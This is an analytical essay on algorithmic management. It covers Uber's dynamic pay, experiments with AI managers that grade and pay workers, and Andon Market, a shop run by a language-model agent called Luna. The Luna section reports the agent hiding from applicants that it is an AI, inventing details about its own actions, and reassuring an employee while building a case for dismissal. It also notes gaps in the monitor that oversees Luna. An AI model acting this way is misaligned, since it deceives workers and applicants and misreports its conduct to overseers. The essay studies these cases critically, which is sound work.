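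Uber's average share stayed the same while the amount it kept rose by 38%, partly because it now takes a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The average of the two shares is 25%, as before, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. The last row of the table also compares periods further apart, January 2020 to February 2022 and March 2023 to October 2024, so inflation explains some of the increase if the figures aren't adjusted for it.

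Binns and colleagues also tested whether drivers' knowledge of pay was still useful. They trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in later years. A score of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. Binns and colleagues conclude that the knowledge drivers had built up may no longer help them.

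Their own results give reason to doubt this. A model trained on data from 2019, long before dynamic pricing, scored 0.83 on 2024 data, almost as good as the 0.89 from a model trained on 2023 data. If the old patterns had become useless, the 2019 model should have failed too. A score of −54 looks more like the result of a badly flawed model than a measure of what an experienced driver could have known.

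Uber rejected the study, calling some of the claims "totally false" and saying that its share, averaged over the week, had been stable for several years, according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. Uber also said that British drivers took home over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from a year earlier, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). The total is weak evidence about hourly pay, since it also rises when more people drive or the same people drive longer. But Uber's claim about its average share agrees with what Binns and colleagues found.

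The study has limits, which are stated in the paper. The drivers volunteered through a campaigning organisation, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most, and they are a small share of the roughly 100,000 in the country. Passenger demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time, and drivers blamed some of the extra waiting on a recruitment drive. Most of these drivers did worse after dynamic pricing was introduced, but the study can't show that dynamic pricing was the cause.

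Evidence from the United States supports the same conclusion but is more limited. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) found that drivers' real income in Chicago declined after a surge in early 2021, though the city's data are anonymous, so the researchers had to simulate which trips belonged to the same driver. Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026) describes a study by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School, who followed three long-serving drivers and found that fares had risen while their pay had not, but the sample is too small to show much about other drivers.

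### Whether the pay is personal

A company that openly offers drivers lower pay is not manipulating them, because they can see that the deal is worse. The more serious accusation is that the algorithm learns how little each driver will accept.

A system that sets pay to maximise the company's earnings could offer less to drivers who need the money more. Suppose a passenger pays £15, and the system can offer the driver £10 or £8. A driver with savings accepts 95% of offers at £10 but only half of those at £8. The company earns an average of 0.95 × £5 = £4.75 per offer at £10 and 0.5 × £7 = £3.50 at £8, so the system offers £10. A driver with rent due accepts 95% of offers at either price. The company still earns an average of £4.75 per offer at £10, but it now earns 0.95 × £7 = £6.65 at £8, so the system offers this driver £8 for the same trip.

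In September 2026 an organisation set up by Worker Info Exchange sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries (Richardson, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, 2026). The campaigners allege that Uber's system analyses how low a fare each driver will accept when short of time or trying to reach a daily sum (Rzeczpospolita, *Kierowcy Ubera z Polski stawiają zarzuty. Właśnie dołączyli do pozwu przeciwko gigantowi*, 2026). If so, Uber would now be using drivers' income targets to lower their pay as well as to keep them on the road. A representative of the Polish drivers said that once a driver had accepted a lower rate, the system learned that they would do so again.

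Uber denies this. It said in an official statement that the app relies only on trip details, traffic, and supply and demand, and that drivers see the amount before they accept. Swissinfo's *Nine hours' work for CHF70* reports the company's more specific statement that it doesn't use drivers' acceptance or cancellation rates to match them with passengers or to personalise fares. Binns and colleagues, however, list the probability that a driver or passenger will cancel among the factors behind dynamic prices. Both statements can be true if Uber estimates that probability for each kind of trip rather than for each driver, but outsiders can't check this.

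Drivers' losses can't settle the question either. Oxera, an economic consultancy that the claimants hired, calculated that 66.7% of British drivers had lost an average of £5,337 a year and that 48% of Dutch drivers had lost €7,508, according to Sol's *Motoristas da Uber avançam com ação milionária em Amesterdão contra o algoritmo* (2026). Even if those figures are right, drivers could have lost that much under a system that treated them all alike. The spread of results in the Oxford-led study is more suggestive, because drivers who gained and drivers who lost had earned similar amounts before the change and didn't differ clearly in hours or experience, though they could still have worked in different places.

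In a direct test, several drivers have to see the same trip at the same time. Eric Gardner ran such a test with seven drivers in 2024 for the campaigning outlet More Perfect Union. Gardner and Quigley, in *We Investigated Uber Again. It’s Worse Than Last Time*, recall that the drivers saw different pay for the same rides and that Uber said the test was wrong. Seven drivers are enough to show that offers can differ but not why, since one driver may be nearer to the passenger than another.

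The two accounts lead to opposite results under the four-question test. If Uber's account is right, a driver sees the destination and the pay and can accept or decline the trip. Uber withholds the passenger's fare for each trip and forbids drivers to ask, which makes it harder for them to decide whether to work for the company, but on that account they still know the terms of each trip they are offered.

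If the claimants are right, the company hides from a driver that an offer is low because of what that driver accepted last week. Using a driver's daily target against them would also be manipulation. The driver loses money in both cases, and disclosure would weaken the effect, because a driver who knew that accepting £8 today meant being offered £8 tomorrow would have a good reason to refuse. Paying a poor driver less because they need the rent might be better described as exploitation, since that need isn't a flaw in their judgement.

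Many drivers believe that refusing jobs hurts them. One told Binns and colleagues that after rejecting two jobs in a row and hearing nothing, a driver starts to wonder whether the system is ignoring them and accepts the next one "whether it suits me or not". Uber says it doesn't penalise refusals. Drivers who did better under dynamic pricing tended to accept somewhat more trips, but that may be because they had better offers or spent less time waiting.

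The belief affects drivers whether or not it is true. A driver who fears being passed over will accept worse trips, so uncertainty about the rules can make drivers obedient without the company punishing anyone. If Uber's statement is accurate, letting an outsider confirm it would help its drivers.

### How small choices produce consent

Lindsey Cameron, a professor at the Wharton School, asked why so many drivers go along with this willingly. In a typical shift, a driver may complete only a dozen rides but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Cameron argues in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* that each interaction gives the driver a small but real choice, such as whether to take a trip, move to another area or stay online. These frequent choices give drivers a sense of control, and they come to comply enthusiastically. Cameron calls this consent, which is not the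 same as informed consent.

Some drivers follow every rule and suggestion, hoping to benefit. Others try to get around the system by switching the app off and on, driving to places where demand is higher, or declining several rides in a row to push up surge prices, the higher fares that apply when passengers outnumber cars. The two groups see themselves as doing opposite things, but Cameron observes that both stay online, which is one of the company's main aims.

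Drivers can stop whenever they like, as Uber says in its defence, but making a choice a hundred times a shift can also keep them driving. Cameron calls this kind of work a "good bad job", which people find attractive and meaningful in ways that hide its structural problems. Most of the drivers Cameron spoke to enjoyed the work or thought it better than their alternatives.

On the four questions, offering drivers small choices seems less like manipulation than like something that makes manipulation easier to miss. Nobody lies to a driver who chooses between two trips. Wanting control is hardly a weakness, and drivers who say the job beats their other options may well be right. Disclosure would probably change little, since a driver can know that both strategies keep them online and still prefer to have the choice. But the small choices give drivers no say over the rules. A driver who spoke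 to Binns and colleagues said they had agreed to dynamic pricing because they had no other option.

When drivers look for busy areas, it is hard to tell whether they are outwitting the system or obeying it. They learn where demand is high from a map in the app, so by chasing high prices they also go where the company wants cars. In Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*, Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille until 2019, says that the higher prices had often gone by the time drivers arrived. An innocent explanation is that everyone saw the same map and the extra cars ended the shortage. But the company could know from its records how often a high price lasts through a ten-minute drive. If it usually doesn't, and the map doesn't show this, then the map gives drivers a false picture of what they will earn, and they pay for the fuel. Adding a line such as "this price usually lasts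 six minutes" would prevent most of the wasted journeys.

Declining rides to raise the price works only for drivers who can organise. If one driver out of fifty refuses every trip, the supply of cars falls by 2%, which will hardly move the price, and that driver loses the fares. If twenty refuse together, supply falls by 40%. An app that deals with each driver separately makes organising harder.

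Drivers have had more success by sharing information. Before Uber banned the practice, some asked passengers what they had paid, and one found that he was getting exactly half of a £64 fare. Ben Ali asked Uber for all the data it held on him and says the company refused or sent only part of it. The 258 drivers in the Oxford-led study each received around 40 files, but could learn little from these until researchers combined them. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers its average weekly share, but it still does not show them its share of each trip.

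Two drivers could begin to test whether pay is personalized by parking side by side and noting who gets the higher offer whenever both phones show the same trip. If offers don't depend on the driver, each should get the higher one about half the time, leaving ties aside. In 100 such trips, there is only about a 4% chance that either driver would get the higher offer more than 60 times. The test would be most revealing if it paired a driver who accepts nearly every offer with one who declines most of them, and if it were repeated with enough pairs to rule out differences in their cars or ratings.

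## Experiments with AI managers that grade and pay people

Few Uber drivers have done the same job under a human manager, so they can't say whether they would accept lower pay from a person or from software. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) compared the two in a small workplace they built in the video game Minecraft. Earlier experiments on AI managers had mixed results, and many only asked people to imagine or pretend that an AI was judging them. In this experiment, two working AI systems tracked what people did, graded them and set their pay.

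### Making pickaxes for a machine

Dong and colleagues recruited 382 Minecraft players as workers and had each try to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. The task takes several steps and can be done in different ways. Before starting, workers rated their own skill as beginner, intermediate or advanced. After each round, the manager gave them one of the same three ratings, which paid a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively. The workers already knew the game, so they had some idea of what rating they deserved.

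Each worker had one of four kinds of manager, assigned at random. Some worked for another player who had finished the training early. These human managers earned a flat 50 cents a round, so they could not earn more by paying workers less. Others had a rule-based AI, which graded them on how quickly they advanced towards a pickaxe. A third group had a video-trained AI, which had learned from crowdworkers' ratings of recorded games. The rest had a human manager who saw the rule-based AI's recommendation before deciding, but these workers saw only that their manager was human.

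| | Human | Human with AI advice | Rule-based AI | Video-trained AI | Workers' own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (no bonus) | 23% | 17% | 11% | 47% | 8% |
| Intermediate (20 cents) | 32% | 52% | 88% | 52% | 61% |
| Advanced (50 cents) | 46% | 31% | 1% | 1% | 31% |
| Average bonus per round | 29 cents | 26 cents | 18 cents | 11 cents | 28 cents if managers had agreed |

The rule-based AI paid bonuses about 40% smaller than human managers did, and the video-trained AI paid bonuses about 60% smaller. Everyone also got $7.80 for taking part, so a worker under the rule-based AI earned about $8.34 in all, 4% less than the $8.67 earned under a human manager. People might react quite differently to losing 40% of the income they live on.

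Nobody designed either AI to save money. Dong and colleagues fitted the rule-based AI to human ratings, yet it almost never gave the top grade. Human managers were rather generous, giving the top grade more often than workers gave it to themselves.

After each evaluation, workers answered six questions about its fairness, such as whether the result was justified. They also reported how much they had enjoyed the task, how hard they had tried, whether they had felt pressured, and whether they had felt free to choose. Dong and colleagues combined these last four answers into a measure of motivation.

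Among workers with human managers, those who got the rating they had given themselves found the evaluation much fairer than those who got a lower one. This gap was less than half as large under the rule-based AI. On average, workers found the two kinds of manager about equally fair. Workers who felt fairly treated in one round were more motivated in the next. Motivation was not clearly lower under the rule-based AI than under human managers.

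Workers found the video-trained AI less fair than human managers, and their motivation fell. Disappointment affected their sense of fairness about as much as it did under human managers.

The difference between the two AIs is less certain for motivation than for fairness. The estimated drop in motivation was 0.07 under the rule-based AI and 0.14 under the video-trained one, each with a margin of error of about 0.12. Only the larger drop is statistically significant, but the two systems could easily have had the same effect.

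### Why people might accept less from a machine

Dong and colleagues think that people see an algorithm as objective and don't read intent into its decisions. A worker who would feel insulted if another player called them a beginner may take a low grade from a program less personally. Dong and colleagues call this a muted emotional response, but they measured it through questions about fairness and did not ask workers what motives they saw in the manager.

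The paper's best evidence comes from the human managers who received AI advice. In that group, how fair workers thought the rating was again depended on whether they got the one they expected, which suggests that having a person deliver the grade brought the resentment back. But these managers often ignored the advice and rated 31% of attempts as advanced, compared with 1% for the rule-based AI, so the two groups of workers weren't reacting to the same grades.

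The response to the video-trained AI doesn't fit this explanation well. Its workers saw the same robot figure and the same label, "Your manager is an AI program", so if believing that a machine has no motive were enough to keep people content, they should have been content too. Dong and colleagues suggest that this system's cuts were too severe, that its way of grading seemed worse, or both.

A simpler explanation is that the rule-based AI disappointed people less badly. It gave fewer zeros than human managers did, 11% compared with 23%, and saved money mostly by withholding the top grade. Someone who expected "advanced" and got "intermediate" still earned 20 cents. A disappointing grade more often meant earning nothing under a human manager, and even more often under the video-trained AI. The analysis of fairness doesn't separate small disappointments from large ones, because it only records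 whether a grade was lower than, equal to or higher than the worker's own. Larger disappointments could therefore explain why workers objected to one AI and not the other, regardless of their attitudes to machines.

The researchers could separate these explanations by letting the rule-based AI decide every grade and falsely telling half the workers that a human had decided. If those workers felt more unfairly treated than the rest, the reason would be what they were told. The existing data make this explanation plausible but don't establish it.

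### When acceptance becomes manipulation

The Minecraft workers accepted a bad deal, but that doesn't mean they were tricked. They knew that a program was grading them, and they saw every grade and payment. They didn't know that human managers were paying other people 11 cents more a round, which might have changed their minds, but the AI wasn't hiding this to keep them working. Being less offended by a machine isn't clearly a mistake either, since there is less reason to take a rule personally if it applies to everyone in the same way. But it would be a mistake to assume that a grade is accurate because it is impartial.

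An allocator could still exploit this tolerance. Suppose the warehouse cuts a daily bonus by €2 for 100 workers, which saves €4,000 over a month of 20 working days. Replacing a worker costs €1,000. If a supervisor announces the cut and six extra people quit each month, the company loses €2,000 a month. If the cut appears on the handset and only two extra people quit, the company gains €2,000 a month. A system that could try both would learn to cut pay through the handset, even with no information about why people are less angry with software.

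This would be manipulation if the company announced cuts by handset because workers would object to the same cuts from a person. It would be a plainer case if the supervisor chose the amount and the handset presented it as the system's decision. Uber's managers gave their texts a woman's name to get a better response, and a company could hide behind a machine's name for the same reason. (Whether people will do something unethical because a machine tells them to is a separate question, which other experiments have tested.)

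Dong and colleagues worry that AI managers will remove the anger that normally restrains employers, which they call "silent exploitation". But the workers in their experiment had few ways to protest. The researchers switched off chat between workers and human managers to keep the conditions comparable, workers couldn't talk to each other, and the job lasted only about 40 minutes. Most of the workers were also young men.

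### Workers who could argue back

Wikipedia's volunteer editors had much better ways to object. Leeds School of Business' *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) describes a study by Jason Thatcher and four co-authors in *MIS Quarterly*. They examined the 2010 introduction of ClueBot, a program that automatically removes vandalism from articles. It caught about 70% of vandalism at the time, but it could also overrule an honest editor.

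The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders while the bot was awaiting approval. Editors who objected couldn't change the program, but they could appeal to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee could require the developers to revise it. The developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions, and its error rate fell over time.

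This case study had no comparison group, so it can't show that editors would have minded a human less. The editors were also volunteers, who could leave without losing income. The study does show that people may contest a machine's judgement in detail even when they have no reason to think it dislikes them. Anger at an unkind manager can lead people to resist, but caring about the articles and having somewhere to complain were enough to make these editors do so.

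*From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports that when AI systems took on a managing role, workers described a presumption that the output was correct. They had fewer chances to ask questions or negotiate an exception than they'd had with a human manager. Some ignored the system, and one manager complained that this "breaks everything for everyone else". Ignoring an instruction is one of the few ways left to object when workers can't discuss it, though the company may see it as stubbornness.

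People may also change how they work when an AI judges them. In an online experiment with a real work task, people who knew that an AI would evaluate them produced more than people who expected a human evaluator, but the quality was lower for a given amount of output. They also used outside tools such as language models more, although this did not seem to explain the difference. An employer who counted only output would miss the lower quality.

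The kind of work may matter too. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,491 American volunteers to write fundraising messages for a non-profit that works on food insecurity, and randomly assigned them to human or AI evaluation. They report evidence of aversion to algorithms. People who give their time to a cause may care more about having a person notice their work than Minecraft players working for a 20-cent bonus do.

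### Effort and trust under a coin-flipping algorithm

In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) tested whether people work differently when an algorithm sets their work requirements. They paired 244 workers with 244 managers. In each of five rounds, a worker had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 sliders on a screen to their midpoints, and earned about six cents for each one. Before each round, either the manager or an algorithm acting for the manager decided whether to impose a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group. Workers who missed the minimum earned nothing, but their managers still earned money for every slider the workers had placed. The workers didn't know that the algorithm decided at random, with a 50% chance of imposing the minimum.

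Workers placed 2.4 more sliders when a human manager imposed the minimum than when the manager did not. When the algorithm imposed it, they placed only 0.2 more, which could easily be chance. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling conclude that human control motivates people in a way that algorithmic control does not.

The full pattern is harder to interpret. The table uses their statistical model to compare all four situations.

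| | No minimum | Minimum imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Human manager decided | Baseline | +2.4 sliders |
| Algorithm decided | +2.1 sliders | +2.3 sliders |

Workers did about equally well in three of the four situations and worse only when a human manager had chosen not to control them. The result might mean that people work harder under a human's orders, or that they relax when a human chooses not to control them. The groups also differed in the practice round, before anyone faced a minimum, when the algorithm's workers placed an average of 1.7 more sliders than the human managers' workers. Human managers also chose whom to control, so their workers weren't randomly assigned to be controlled or not. Control had no detectable effect in the first of the five rounds, which the researchers had planned to analyse on its own.

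Afterwards, each worker played one round of a trust game like the one Dezfouli and colleagues used, with 100 points to keep or send to the manager. Workers who had faced a minimum were less likely to send anything, and it made no detectable difference who had imposed it. Only 23 of the 240 workers in this analysis sent nothing, so the result depends on a few people. If the result replicates, an employer can't count on workers to blame the software for harsh terms, because some workers trusted a manager less after a decision the manager had no say in.

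The workers' opinions of the control itself fit the Minecraft results better. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated a minimum as more benevolent when an algorithm imposed it (58) than when a human did (51). They also reported more motivation under the algorithm's minimum. But this preference seemed to reverse when the minimum was high. With a minimum of four sliders, workers rated the algorithm's control at 71 for benevolence and a human's at 55. With a minimum of 26, which about half of them had reason to fear missing, they rated the algorithm's at 38 and a human's at 50. The groups are too small for this reversal to be strong evidence, but the Minecraft players also tolerated the AI that rarely left them with nothing and resented the one that often did.

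### Enjoyment and results

An AI manager may also decide which work is left for people. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans and 21 language models to play a manager assigning each of a series of projects to either a human employee or an AI system. For each project, they told the manager how much more accurate one was expected to be than the other, in points out of 100, and how much the employee would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, from −100 to 100.

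If Δ is the human's accuracy minus the AI's, and e is the employee's enjoyment, the model of people's choices is

P(assign to human) = σ(b₀ + b₁Δ + b₂e)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The ratio b₁/b₂ gives an exchange rate, the number of enjoyment points that offset one point of accuracy. For the 200 people who heard nothing about a project's importance, it was about 3.5. If the AI was ten points more accurate, the employee had to enjoy the project about 35 points more than usual to make up for it. People gave more weight to sparing an employee something unpleasant than to giving them something pleasant.

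Most of the models also gave enjoyment some weight, but they varied widely. Thirteen of the 21 differed clearly from people, and eight of those gave enjoyment less weight than people did. GPT-5 usually chose whoever was more accurate and gave enjoyment a little weight.

Another 600 people saw each project marked as low, medium or high stakes for the organisation. They treated one point of accuracy as worth 3.0 points of a worker's enjoyment at low stakes and 6.1 at high stakes. Suppose Ines would enjoy a job 50 points more than her usual work, but an AI would do it ten points more accurately. Leaving aside any general preference for people or machines, a typical participant would give Ines the job at low stakes, where she needs about 30 points of extra enjoyment to get it, and would give it to the AI at high stakes, where she needs about 61.

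The models responded much more strongly to the stakes. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 gave enjoyment more weight than people did. At high stakes, 19 gave it less, and for five, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, enjoyment never outweighed accuracy. An employer could therefore make such a model disregard its workers' preferences without telling it to, by marking every job as high stakes. Testing it only on low-stakes jobs would make it seem unusually considerate.

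The participants were not professional managers, and they made choices about imaginary employees. A language model that manages a real shop has to work out what its staff enjoy. Collins and colleagues also told everyone that enjoyment was already reflected in the accuracy figures and that each project involved a different, randomly chosen worker, so nobody had a reason to prevent employees from quitting by keeping them happy. A real allocator would have that reason. It would also need a record of what Ines likes, and could use that record to work out which jobs she would do for less money.

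## Andon Market: a shop whose staff report to a language model

Since April 2026 a language model has managed the staff of Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that sells candles, books, games and art prints. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents behave in the real world, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, and told it to open a shop and make a profit.

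Luna first ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist (2026), and the founders said at the start that they would switch to newer models as they came out. It was running Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended dismissing an employee, and Claude Fable 5 during a similar case of lateness in July. Several models have therefore run under the name "Luna", and how one of them behaved is only a rough guide to how the next will behave.

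### What Luna controls

Luna has a company card, internet access, email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras. It chose the stock, the prices and the opening hours, and it hired the staff. Workers deal with it through the messaging app Slack, where it can give them tasks, ask for photos of the shop and change their shifts, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, including staff schedules, most of them without human input.

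Besides assigning tasks, Luna can hold conversations, watch people and recruit them. If a language model in charge of workers tended to manipulate them, these abilities would give it many opportunities to do so.

Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". Andon Labs staff decide personnel matters and sort out workers' pay when Luna cancels a shift. A monitoring program compares Luna's behaviour with its written instructions and alerts the company if Luna breaks them. Luna calls the humans it consults "the Board", and Andon Market's website is signed "Luna, Owner", although Andon Labs owns the shop.

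These protections are good for the workers but limit what anyone can learn from the shop. A manager has less power over someone whose pay is guaranteed than over a driver who earns nothing between trips. The monitor can catch Luna breaking a rule, but Luna could still influence staff in ways that no rule prohibits without setting off an alert.

### Applicants who didn't know

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed about 20 people with its camera off, in calls of five to 15 minutes. It offered some of them work after a single call. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), when one applicant remarked that they couldn't see its face, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face.

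Luna said it had not disclosed that it was AI-operated because this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing". It said disclosure would confuse candidates and "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* calls the hiring the more troubling half of the story, and it is right, because Luna's explanation is the strongest evidence of manipulation at the shop.

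On the four-question test, Luna withheld the fact that it was an AI, which plainly matters to a person choosing a job. It relied on people's assumption that an interviewer is human, which is reasonable and not really a weakness in judgement. Luna said it didn't disclose this because doing so would have changed some people's decisions. Whether or not any law required disclosure, that comes very close to manipulation as Strudler describes it.

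It is harder to say whether this hurt anyone. One employee told TIME that working for an AI was unpleasant but that they needed the job, according to Профиль's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian account of the magazine's report. That employee may have known about Luna from the start. But someone who needs the money can turn down an offer much more easily than leave a job they have begun, so a manager that tells people it is an AI only after hiring them will keep some who would otherwise have said no.

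Luna's reason is also narrower than its conduct. An employer might sensibly leave an odd fact out of an advertisement so that people read the rest of it, and then mention it at the start of the first call. The worry about people giving up "before they even read the role" doesn't apply to an applicant who is already being interviewed. (The shop had no such worry about customers, whom it welcomed with a sign announcing the "First AI run store!!!")

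Luna's explanation might not be the real cause, though. Language models can produce a plausible reason for almost anything they have done, and Luna may have written the kind of job advertisement it had seen most often, which doesn't say whether the manager is an AI. Andon Labs could test this fairly easily by putting Luna in the same situation hundreds of times and telling it in half of the runs that applicants are keen to work for an AI. If Luna mentioned that it was an AI much more often in those runs, the effect it expected this to have on applicants would be part of the reason it left this out.

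### Invented tea and a rule about phones

Luna has made false statements about its own actions, including some about tea and the shop's lease, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* reports that Luna later admitted in an email that it had made up the tea, and said it tended to fabricate details under pressure.

This looks like a mistake. The shop had very little to gain from making up the tea, and an agent trying to deceive people for profit probably wouldn't write to them afterwards to correct itself. Luna's explanation is no more reliable than its other accounts of itself, but it fits a common fault of language models, which often fill gaps in their knowledge with something that sounds right.

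A detail that Luna invents without meaning to deceive can still influence a worker just as a lie would. Suppose Luna tells someone on the late shift that a delivery will arrive at 7:15, when no supplier has promised one. The worker stays and loses the same part of their evening whether Luna invented the delivery to keep them there or only filled in a plausible detail. The difference matters more for what happens next, because if Luna invents details without that aim, some of them will send workers home early.

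Luna also used the cameras to supervise staff, and it made the handbook rules stricter after footage showed a worker on their phone. Some workers will dislike this, but a rule that everyone can read is an open instruction. It would be less open if the staff thought the cameras were there only to catch thieves, because they would be wrong about who was watching and why. Even so, Luna responded to one person's behaviour with a rule for everybody, roughly the opposite of the targeting that Susser and colleagues describe. It would be manipulative to use the same footage to learn which worker never objects to staying late, and then keep asking that worker to do so.

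### Lost shifts

Much of the evidence suggests that Luna wasn't organised enough to steer anyone. SFist reports that it got the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule staff. The Next Web reports that the problem came a day later, when Luna lost the rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Luna also scheduled too few people for a busy weekend, then revised the plan after discussing it with the team.

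An urgent request to come in on a day off pressures people because they don't want to let the shop down. But the shop did need someone, so the request gave them a true reason. It would become manipulation if the manager created the emergencies because people agree to things in an emergency that they would refuse in a planned rota. The warehouse allocator could gradually learn to do this, but Luna apparently doesn't learn by trial and error from the shop's results, so a lost file is a much better explanation for the emergencies.

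Luna's employees don't seem to have felt pushed around. For *the first human fired by ai* (2026), Pirate Wires interviewed a part-time worker who had been there since the shop opened on 1 April and was one of three people Luna had hired before the dismissal. He called his manager "a damn near non-entity" and the job the easiest he had ever had. He was more bothered that Luna couldn't make the shop profitable.

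His opinion doesn't rule out influence he didn't notice, but a manager trying to get more out of its workers would presumably have made the job harder than that. Luna had good reason to try, since the shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186 after about five months.

### Seventeen late arrivals

Andon Labs announced on 14 August 2026 that Luna had decided to fire an employee. The company believed this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. Luna probably made the decision some weeks before the announcement, because News Anyway describes the July lateness as coming after the decision.

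Luna had written a staff handbook after someone asked whether the shop had any basic rules. Under its attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to fewer hours or dismissal. According to TechFeed, Luna wrote the handbook six days before hiring the person it later dismissed. The handbook then dropped out of Luna's working memory.

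The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate they would be late three times in about four shifts, so a manager following the policy could have issued a warning within the first week or so. Luna recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. One Sunday, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. On another day they told Luna they would be in at 10:45, and it replied that this was "no problem at all" and that the first hour was always quiet. They clocked in at 11:08.

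Forgetting the handbook may not be the whole explanation. The policy counted only unexcused lateness, and Luna excused the employee each time, so the count might never have reached three even if Luna had remembered the rules.

A series of messages from an Andon Labs employee changed Luna's view. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes Luna's side of the exchange at length, and Профиль gives more of the employee's side.

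| What the human told Luna | What Luna did next |
|---|---|
| Nothing about lateness | Excused it |
| Search your memory for the handbook | Proposed a documented verbal warning |
| Formal conversations have already taken place; consider whether this is the right place for the employee | Recommended dismissal |

When Luna proposed the warning, it wrote that dismissal would be premature because there was "no prior formal step on file", but that it was ready to go further if the human saw a reason to. The human then gave it a reason. Petersson admitted that the last message was a leading question. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, since Luna had advised that a human should deliver the news in a conversation.

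The Next Web reports that Luna had been giving the employee progressive warnings and extra training for months. This is hard to reconcile with Luna's statement that it had no formal step on file, and the log is better evidence than the article. The earlier warnings seem to have come from humans, in conversations that Luna had no record of.

The clearest influence in this episode was the human's influence on Luna. Luna offered to be tougher if asked, the human hinted at the answer, and Luna gave it. Andon Labs published the exchange, but a less open employer could have the same conversation in private and, like the warehouse supervisor who cuts pay through the handset, present the result as the system's decision.

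Andon Labs also replayed the situation with seven leading models and said that most would have made the same decision. If the replay kept the human's messages, it shows only that most models agree with a strong hint from their employer, not that any would have raised the subject unprompted. In July, an employee who had promised to be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged "no issue".

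### Kind messages with consequences

Luna's leniency may have harmed the employee more than strictness would have. An employee who is told "no problem at all" has some reason to believe it. If Luna had mentioned the attendance policy after the third late arrival, the employee could have bought an alarm clock or looked for another job. The dismissal was probably not a complete surprise, because humans had also given warnings, but those warnings conflicted with Luna's messages.

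This was misleading, and it mattered to a decision that the employee made nearly every working day. But it wasn't manipulation in any useful sense, because Luna's reassurance worked against the shop, which lost opening hours, and there is no sign that Luna sent it to build a case for dismissal. A company that forgave lateness to build up a record it could later use to dismiss someone would be manipulating them.

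In a more troubling exchange in the logs, the employee wrote that they were leaving the shop during a shift. Luna replied "STOP, please do not leave", said that nobody else was working, and told them to come straight back. It offered to handle whatever they needed remotely and added "I've got you". It then reported to the Board that the front-door camera showed the shop unattended, and that this "reinforces the separation already greenlit".

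The manager promised the employee support when it already knew they were going to lose their job and was adding to the case against them. The order to return was reasonable and the stated reason for it was true, but the promise left a false impression. Someone who knew about the decision might not have turned around.

Human managers also keep quiet about a dismissal until they can discuss it properly, and the people at Andon Labs, who had approved this one, were keeping quiet too. The friendly tone could easily be habit, since Luna wrote to staff that way when nothing was at stake. Luna's purpose is therefore hard to establish from a single message, and a better test would be to compare many messages from before and after such a decision. If Luna became warmer to staff only when it needed something from them and had bad news to hide, habit would no longer explain the tone.

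### Eggs in Stockholm

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs in its first week, though the kitchen had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilos of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

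The baristas could overrule Mona about eggs because they know about eggs and could see the mistake. A worker can't inspect a rota in the same way. If Mona gave the dullest shifts to whoever complained least, each shift would look normal, and several people would have to compare schedules to see the pattern. Staff who laugh at Mona's orders are not accepting them uncritically, but mocking its obvious mistakes might make them less suspicious of it, because they would stop thinking it capable of anything clever.

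### The company that runs the shop also describes it

Nearly everything known about Luna's conversations with staff comes from Andon Labs, which chose what to publish and stands to gain from publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that the shop has no clear purpose except as marketing for Andon Labs, and concedes that reporting on the dismissal helps the company.

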